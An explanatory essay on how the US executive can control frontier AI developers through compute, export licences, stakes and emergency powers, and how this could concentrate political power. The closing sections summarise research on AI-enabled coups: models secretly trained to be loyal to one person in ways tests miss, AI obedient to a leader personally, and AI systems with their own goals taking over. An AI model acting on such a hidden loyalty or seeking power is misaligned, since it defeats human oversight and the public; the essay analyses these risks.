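# Government control over frontier AI developers and the politicisation of AI oversight

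## Who holds the computing power behind advanced AI, and who oversees it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States in 2026, these are mostly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). Government control over such a developer means that a president or an agency can decide what the company builds, releases or withholds, and for whom, whether or not the state owns any of it. Governments have ordinary reasons to want some of this control. For example, a model that can help a company's engineers find flaws in its software can also help an attacker find them. The risk is that officials who can steer a handful of companies may do so for their own benefit, treating firms that support them leniently and other firms harshly. Oversight becomes politicised when its decisions follow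 the political interests of those in office instead of technical and legal criteria.

The companies are few largely because of what the hardware costs, so the subject starts there.

### What compute is, and why few companies have enough

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The chips are specialised processors, many descended from the graphics cards in gaming computers. A frontier model needs at least tens of thousands of these chips working together.

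Developers train a model by running a very large body of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. One training run takes far more computing power than one answer, but a popular product gives billions of answers, so inference also uses a lot in total. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for inference and half for research and development, including training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them. The distinction matters for control because withholding computing power for training can stop a model from being created, while withholding it for inference can stop people from using a model that already exists.

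Developers buy so much compute because using more of it has reliably improved their models. Under the "scaling laws" that researchers have measured, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Higher spending made up the difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 figure. Very few organisations can raise that much money.

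According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a developer with less hardware can still belong to the frontier if its models are competitive, as with the leading Chinese laboratories. But nobody has shown how to stay at the frontier for long on a small budget.

### From lithography machines to developers

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The narrowest point in the supply chain is the machines for the finest patterns, which need extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that can print these patterns commercially.

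Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the new AI computing power from the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025. Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, made up about 22%, AMD's and Amazon's about 5% each, and Huawei's 3%. These figures are based on H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Actual performance can differ from these rated specifications.

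Most companies that design advanced AI chips have no factory that could make them. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that one manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced chips. That manufacturer is TSMC, in Taiwan. Companies that design their own chips to depend less on Nvidia tend to have them made by TSMC too. For example, TSMC makes Microsoft's January 2026 chip, the Maia 200 (IEEE ComSoc, *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*).

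Most of the finished chips go to "hyperscalers", the companies that run data centres on the largest scale: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. All of them except Meta rent capacity to other firms. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' combined share of the world's AI compute grew slowly, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter at the end of 2025, and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

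Developers come last in the chain, and the largest of them own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI.

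Together, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds. A few companies own most of the compute, but the frontier developers don't yet have most of it. That may change. In one illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. The author rightly calls this naive, since it assumes that the money and the chips keep coming at the present rate.

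### How concentrated is that?

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A single company with the whole market gives an index of 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal companies give 100.

At the end of 2025, Google owned 5 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the other four hyperscalers.

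| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 | 71% | 1,239 |

The other owners hold the remaining 29%. They would add almost nothing to the index if they were all tiny, and about 145 (29 × 5) if each were as big as Oracle, so the index lies between roughly 1,240 and 1,385. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, so the ownership of compute does not meet that threshold. The same calculation for chip design, using the shares above, gives about 4,800.

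The ownership result is partly reassuring for customers buying cloud capacity, because competition among the five owners limits what each can charge. That competition does much less to limit what a government can demand of all of them at once. The index treats the five as independent, but all are American companies under one president and one body of federal law. Counted as a single block, they have a 71% share, which alone would add about 5,000 (71²) to the index.

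### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give the standard account of why governments try to control AI through hardware. They argue that computing power is detectable, quantifiable and excludable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI computing installations are easy to detect because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a large data centre covers the area of several football fields and needs permits and a grid connection. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was renting 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, enough to supply around 1.5 million American homes. An aerial photograph shows a building and its cooling plant but not the work going on inside, so an official has to ask the operator which model is running there.

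Computing power is also easy to count because chips have published specifications, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The weakness of such thresholds is that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

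The most important property of computing power for the rest of the argument is excludability, meaning that its holder can withhold it from others. Two users can't run different jobs on the same computing power at once, and whoever has the chip can cut the connection. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can copy a published method or a model's published weights at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

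Smuggling is the obvious evidence against tight government control of computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for the Nvidia computing power that Chinese customers have bought legally since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, so the illegal trade may have been larger than the legal one. But even 1.6 million would be only about 8% of the world total, and smuggling helps foreign buyers who can use chips in modest batches. A US developer that rents a gigawatt of data center capacity in Texas can't avoid government control this way. The physical properties of compute probably give the American government a firmer hold on American companies than on the foreign rivals that prompted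 the export rules.

Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute. They recommend that governments exclude small-scale computing from compute controls, use such controls only where a risk justifies acting in advance, and limit every control with substantive and procedural safeguards.

### Which parts of the US government deal with AI

No single US agency regulates AI. Several share the work, largely under laws that Congress wrote with other things in mind.

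- The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips and tests AI models through a centre called CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.
- The Pentagon buys AI systems for the armed forces and can exclude a supplier on security grounds.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law against AI companies, as it does against most other businesses.
- The Justice Department prosecutes crimes such as chip smuggling, brings antitrust cases and defends other agencies in court.
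- The White House offices, chiefly the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget, help prepare the president's orders on AI, coordinate the agencies and set rules for how federal departments buy and use it.

Much of this work involves discretion. Officials decide who gets a licence to export advanced chips, and whether a shipment is a crime can depend on having one. By early 2026 the government had approved licences for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. In the same year the Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they had unlawfully shipped at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers there.

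### Owning compute, controlling a model, holding power

The claim that those who own the chips hold the power requires separate arguments that owning the chips gives them control of the AI and that controlling the AI gives them power.

The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, had roughly 510,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's notes, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, and OpenAI uses them without, as far as Epoch knows, owning any part of the site. Owning the chips does not let Oracle decide how OpenAI trains a model or what the model refuses to do. Similarly, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has a competing AI laboratory, but this does not give Musk control of Claude. Data centre owners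 do have leverage, because they can raise the price, decline to renew or, within the limits of the contract, switch the machines off.

Controlling a model means deciding how the developer trains it, what it will do and who may use it. Political power here means the ability to make decisions that bind everyone and that few others can stop. A company can have complete control of a highly capable coding assistant without having political power. Control becomes political power only if a state or the public depends on the model's work, and the courts, legislators and competitors who might object are too weak or too late to stop the company's decisions.

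A government can gain a say in what an AI developer does by buying a stake in it. But a state that owns no shares or chips can still tell a company what to release if it can refuse the company a licence or cancel a contract with it.

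## The means by which a government can control a few AI developers

The executive's control over a developer need not match its ownership stake. The US government owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but has agreed, in nearly every case, to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends. It has no financial stake in U.S. Steel but holds a special share that lets the president forbid the company to move jobs abroad.

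Regulation under a statute is narrower than executive control. Congress writes a rule for every firm that fits a description, an agency applies it, and a judge can check whether the text allows what the agency did. The White House can also exert control informally, for example by phoning a company. Nationalisation is the most extreme form of control, in which the state takes over all or a majority of a company and appoints the people who run it.

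Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses "nationalisation" loosely. He argues that it begins with equity stakes, dependence on government contracts, export controls and security vetoes, and has therefore already begun in AI. He is right that a government can get much of what it wants by these routes. But using one word for both an export licence and a takeover obscures whether a court will hear a resisting company's case, which is what the company most needs to know.

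### Requests and contracts

An official can informally pressure a developer by asking it to do something, a practice also called jawboning. This needs no statute, and the official doesn't have to prove anything to anyone. The company has reason to comply because it expects to need a licence, a contract or goodwill from the same people later.

Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 over alleged misconduct and reinstated him within two weeks. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, the board allegedly reversed itself under intense White House lobbying, and Trump said on television that he "felt very strongly about it". If that account is right, the president influenced who runs the largest supplier of AI chips without issuing a formal order.

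Courts can stop officials from coercing companies but not from persuading them, and it is hard to prove that officials have crossed that line. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech they dislike. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, people complained that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove their posts. The Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue because they could not show that the requests had caused the removals. If an AI developer quietly complies with government pressure, there is even less evidence to bring to court.

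The government can put pressure on a developer by withholding or ending contracts. Agencies choose what they buy and on what terms, and a standard clause lets them end most purchases "for convenience", without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. The supplier recovers its costs but not the profit it expected. It can protest an award, or argue that officials acted in bad faith or retaliated against its speech, though judges start from the presumption that officials acted properly. The government can also use contract terms to influence the product itself. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires that any language models agencies buy be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

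Contract payments alone give a government little leverage over frontier AI developers. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, puts the Pentagon's contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at $800 million in total. OpenAI alone expected to spend about sixty times that on compute in 2026. Procurement law also lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. Exclusion can hurt a developer more than losing the contract if its other customers drop it too.

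### Export licences and merger review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but its regulations also let it send one company a private "is informed" letter, requiring that company to get a licence to ship a particular product to a particular country or customer. BIS has to assert a risk, such as military use, but it doesn't have to prove the risk or publish the letter, so competitors may not know the letter exists.

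In April 2025 BIS used this power to stop Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weaker chip to comply with earlier rules. It told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion.

Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts normally strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but it can't win by showing that a decision was unreasonable.

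Export controls can restrict what an AI developer does inside its own country as well as what it sends abroad. Sending a model's weights abroad can count as an export, and so can showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California. In June 2026 the US government applied an export order to a model, Anthropic's Fable 5. The controls have not covered renting computing power to foreigners over the internet. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend them to cloud services. Purely domestic sales are still not covered.

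Merger review affects a developer only when it buys another company, sells itself or takes in certain investors. Under the Clayton Act, the Justice Department or the FTC can challenge a deal whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". The agency bears the burden of proof and generally needs a federal judge to block the deal while the case is pending, so courts can review antitrust action more thoroughly than any other means on this list. During an investigation, however, an agency can demand documents for months without ever filing a case.

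Courts have much less power to review government decisions about foreign buyers under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, examines the purchase. The president can prohibit it only after finding that there is credible evidence the foreign owner might act against national security and that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat. Courts cannot review those findings. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held only that a company has a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

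### The deals with U.S. Steel, Intel, Nvidia and AMD

Since 2025 the Trump administration has used powers like these to bargain with companies. In each of the best-known cases, the government held something a company needed and released it in exchange for concessions.

Japan's Nippon Steel needed CFIUS clearance to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump ordered a new review that April. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, write that no president had previously reopened a review that a predecessor had closed. Trump approved the deal in June, on condition that U.S. Steel issue a "golden share" to the president. The share lets the president appoint one director, and U.S. Steel needs his consent to cut promised investment, change its name or headquarters,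 move production or jobs abroad, buy significant American competitors or, in some cases, close a plant.

According to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, company filings give the powers attached to the U.S. Steel share to Trump or his designee while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments when anyone else is. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump stated that he holds the share and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer as director.

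The people involved describe the golden share's effect differently. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that the government had not needed to use the share but that it had affected the company's decisions "a little bit" (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, said that nothing in the arrangement stops the company from doing what it wants, and denied that Trump had vetoed the closure of a plant in Granite City, Illinois (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). He conceded that closing a plant would require approval. Both men could be right, because a veto works mostly by discouraging companies from proposing what the government might reject.

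By September 2026 the golden share was a factor in the company's pay talks. Labour scholars in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, thought the share gave the union some job protections it would otherwise have had to bargain for. Labour observers also expected the company to be warier of raising wages when it could not freely change its investment plans.

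Cooley and colleagues object that CFIUS could now "effectively nationalize" any business with a conceivable link to national or economic security. That overstates its reach a little, since the method applies only to foreign acquisitions. Their other objection, that no approval is ever final if each president can reopen a predecessor's decisions, seems harder to answer.

Intel's deal began with money the government had already awarded it under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that he had suggested the government take a 10% stake and that Tan had agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

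Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a filing to the US securities regulator, gives the terms of the government's share purchase. The government would pay $8.87 billion for up to 433 million shares, at an average of about $20.47 each, which was below the market price. Of that money, $5.7 billion is accelerated grant funding and $3.2 billion is for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. 159 million of the shares stay in escrow until the government pays the Secure Enclave money. If it never pays some of that money, for any reason, it still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free. The government can also buy another 241 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51% within five years.

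The Commerce Department must vote its Intel shares with the company's board, with exceptions such as proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. On paper, the government also gave up several of its earlier powers in exchange for the shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the grant conditions that the government dropped, including project milestones, workforce requirements and a share of the projects' surplus cash. Limits on share buybacks and on expansion in certain foreign countries stayed in place.

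The main legal objection is that Congress provided the money for grants and never voted to buy a company's stock. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". The government still held the stake in October 2026, when Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* valued it at roughly $41 billion. Mint counted 43 announced deals involving shares or warrants, costing around $30 billion in total. Analysts consider the structures of many of these deals legally untested. Supporters can point to the gain on the Intel stake and to more secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a government which regulates companies and buys from them should not also own some of them, because ownership gives it a reason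 to favour those companies over their competitors.

After the April 2025 restriction, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed that August to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and the administration let those sales go ahead. Nvidia told investors the same month that the government had not published a regulation codifying the payment.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 in return for the government taking 25% of the sales. A year later, Huang told members of Congress that Trump had first asked for 50%, that Huang had countered with 15%, and that he had agreed when Trump settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, citing the transcript).

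The administration could not simply charge for the licence, because the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on exports from a state and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 it reached the same result in two steps. BIS agreed to consider licences for the H200 and comparable chips case by case, provided that a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. The next day Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing, before they go on to China. Chips that stay for use in American data centres, research or startups are exempt, as Mayer Brown explains.

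CNAS suggests that the testing rule may be a way round the constitutional ban on export taxes, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* makes a similar point about the ban on fees. The government can answer that section 232 authorises import tariffs and that testing has its own purpose, which is to check that a chip is no more powerful than its licence allows. But the tariff looks very much like an export tax, because nearly every chip that stays in the United States is exempt.

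Another objection is that paying the Treasury does not make a dangerous chip sale to China safer, and that if the sale is safe, the government has no security reason to charge for permission. The best reply is that a modest risk may be worth taking for the revenue and to keep Chinese customers on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the second reason when he defended the rule. The rule also caps each chip's sales to China at half of its US sales, though CNAS notes that the administration can change the cap at any time.

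Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that by May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies had asked to sell to China. Approval did not guarantee delivery, because Beijing was also restricting imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and had stopped shipping them by mid-November, while around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong. Even if the tariff had applied to all of that quarter's sales, it would have raised only about $600 million.

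### Proposals for a stake in the developers

None of the stakes that CBS News or Mint describes is in a frontier developer, but several people proposed one in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50% of the big AI companies and hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. Chivers (2026) reports in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that the plan includes board seats, which makes it the closest thing to nationalisation that a prominent American politician has proposed. According to Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, US officials had by then held preliminary talks with AI companies about giving up shares voluntarily, and Trump said of the idea, "We'll look into that."

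By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a smaller version. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that each leading company would give the government a 5% stake. When *TIME* asked Trump around the start of October about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a source had told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks about such a stake.

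At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, more than twice what the government had spent on all its other stakes. It would still carry only 5% of the votes, so it would be more likely to affect control indirectly. A government with $70 billion in one developer has a financial reason to treat it leniently, and a developer that has made such a gift may expect something in return.

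### Compulsion, emergencies and seizure

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders without bargaining and fill them before all others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The president must judge these steps "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", but the act defines national defense broadly. Presidents usually delegate the details to the Commerce or Defense Department. In March 2020 Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators. Another part of the act, which lets the government demand information from industry, was the legal basis for Biden's 2023 reporting rule on large training runs.

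The act gives the government strong power over computing resources. If the government ordered a large block of chips from a cloud company, its order would take priority, and a developer renting those chips could lose access to them. The government could also fairly easily order a model that a developer already sells. It is much less clear whether officials could make a developer train a new model or remove the safeguards from an existing one, because the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. The government would presumably argue that a model without safeguards is the same product with different settings. A judge could decide whether that is true, but would have little basis for questioning whether the order was "necessary or appropriate".

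Emergency powers depend on a presidential declaration, which judges rarely question. The most used statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. This power could reach a developer's foreign investors or customers, but it is poorly suited to controlling the company's domestic business. Courts do enforce the act's limits. In 2020 federal judges stopped Trump from banning TikTok, partly because the act exempts "informational materials". A developer might claim the same exemption for what its models write. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs.

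Seizure means officials take possession of a company's property and run it. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a data centre as a plant, or model weights as the kind of article the law covers. Under any statute, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading developer.

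### Truman's steel mills and the limits of presidential power

The leading case on these limits is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to close most of the country's steel mills. President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize them and keep them running. No statute authorised this. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes, and Truman's lawyers considered the seizure procedures that did exist too slow. The companies went to court at once, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

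Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out what became the standard test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, because he then has Congress's power as well as his own. When Congress has been silent, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the matter.

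By this test, export licensing and CFIUS review are mostly safe, since Congress created both. A president who seized OpenAI by decree alone would probably lose, as Truman did. The Intel stake arguably falls between these cases, because the CHIPS Act was designed to provide subsidies and Congress did not vote on the purchase. The original 15% payment on chip sales looks weakest, given the ban on licence fees, although the government could argue that the companies paid voluntarily.

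But courts can apply Jackson's categories only if somebody sues. The steel companies sued because the government had seized their mills. Intel and Nvidia agreed to their terms, so they have little reason to sue and would have a weak case if they did. A taxpayer or competitor would have to show that the deal caused them a concrete injury. A president may therefore get more lasting control from a bargain of doubtful legality than from an open seizure.

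| Means | Speed | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Hours | Coercion, usually over speech, and only with proof |
| Procurement terms | Days to end a contract, months to write new terms | Unfair awards, bad faith, retaliation for speech |
| Private export letter | Immediate on receipt | Constitutional claims and acts outside the statute, but not reasonableness |
| Antitrust challenge | Months to years | The whole case |
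| Foreign-investment review | Up to about 15 weeks for one round | Fair procedure and constitutional claims, but not the president's findings |
| Equity stake, golden share or revenue share | Weeks to months | Legal authority, if someone with a concrete injury sues |
| Defense Production Act order | Days | Whether the order fits the statute, with deference on the need for it |
| Emergency powers | Immediate on signature | The scope of the statute, but rarely the emergency itself |
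| Seizure | About a day | Legal authority and compensation; the 1952 case took eight weeks |

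## The argument that such control would concentrate political power

American presidents have had export controls, procurement rules and emergency powers for decades, and no president has used them to escape the courts or an election. The worry about AI is that these powers will reach much further once the companies on the receiving end make systems that can do the work of officials, analysts and soldiers. As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

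1. Rulers have needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse it.
2. Advanced AI can replace much of that cooperation.
3. A few developers hold the most capable AI.
4. The executive can direct those developers.
5. Courts, legislatures and government staff would be too slow, or too dependent on the executive, to stop misuse.

If all of these premises are true, a president and a few allies could make decisions that bind everyone, and hardly anyone could stop them. The argument needs all five, so it is weaker than it may sound. As an illustration, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). But a 33% chance of losing constitutional government would be intolerable, so a critic has to show that at least one premise is quite unlikely, not merely open to doubt.

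### Why governments need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve people's interests, to the extent that they do, largely because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

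They cite rentier states, which rely mainly on outside income such as oil revenue, as evidence of what happens when this dependence weakens. Such a state's government has little need to tax its citizens, so they have less influence over it, and it can spend the outside income on keeping the army and the elite loyal. A government that raised most of its revenue from the profits of AI systems might be in a similar position.

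On this account, security forces restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders. They may also overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it treats the population they come from too badly. Automation weakens both restraints, because AI systems that a government controls have no personal ties to the population. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate their security forces for ordinary reasons, such as cost and competition with other states, without anyone planning to seize power.

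Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is about people who do plan to. The authors identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could fill the government or the army with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a disposition to serve one person that tests do not reveal.
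- A small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's, and use them for planning or cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

Executive control over developers most directly raises the risks of personal obedience and exclusive access. A president who sets the terms of government contracts could demand models that put his instructions first, and one who decides what companies release could keep the best models for his own staff. Secret loyalties are more of a danger from company insiders, who can plant them on their own, whereas an official would need an accomplice.

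One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the plotters would be taking a large risk. They would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. A human coup might therefore make it easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take over.

A weaker state is not necessarily a safer one. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, using the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Acemoglu and Robinson hold that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. They call a state that overpowers society a despotic Leviathan and one too weak to govern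 an absent Leviathan. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) classes China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as despotic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as absent. It places the United States inside the corridor, tilted somewhat more towards the state than Britain.

Bullock and his co-authors think AGI could make a government either too powerful or too weak. The government could use AGI for surveillance and control on a scale that was never possible before, or AGI could spread so fast to groups outside the state that the government could no longer govern. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* compares the problem to walking a highwire, where leaning hard away from one fall makes the other more likely.

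### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple calculation shows why it might matter how many people a ruler needs. Suppose that an unlawful order takes n people to carry out, that each of them refuses with probability q, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, this gives:

| People needed | Chance that all comply |
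|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The need for many people's cooperation is a strong safeguard against a plot, even when each person is very likely to obey. If each person had an independent 99% chance of obeying and a single refusal would stop the plot, automation that cut the number of people needed from 1,000 to 50 would raise the plotters' chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to about 3 in 5.

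But people don't decide independently. They have the same commanders, hear the same news and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that nine times out of ten the order looks lawful and nobody refuses, while one time in ten it looks plainly criminal and each person refuses with probability 10%. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the chance that everyone complies is now about 90%. That chance is almost the same for 50 people as for 1,000, because it depends almost entirely on how the order looks. In that case automating most of the jobs would do very little to help a ruler secure full compliance, but he could gain a lot by controlling the legal advice and the news.

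The formula also assumes that every person is indispensable, but officials seldom are. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson resigned and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. If a ruler can replace those who refuse, a larger staff may even make his orders more likely to be carried out. If an order fails only when more than 5% of the people refuse, and each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, a group of 50 would stop it about 1.4% of the time. A group of 1,000 would almost never stop it, because about ten people would refuse on average and stopping the order would take at least 51.

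Refusals can also spread, which helps people resisting a takeover. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The coup collapsed within three days. Those who refused had skills the plotters needed at that moment, and each could see that others were wavering too.

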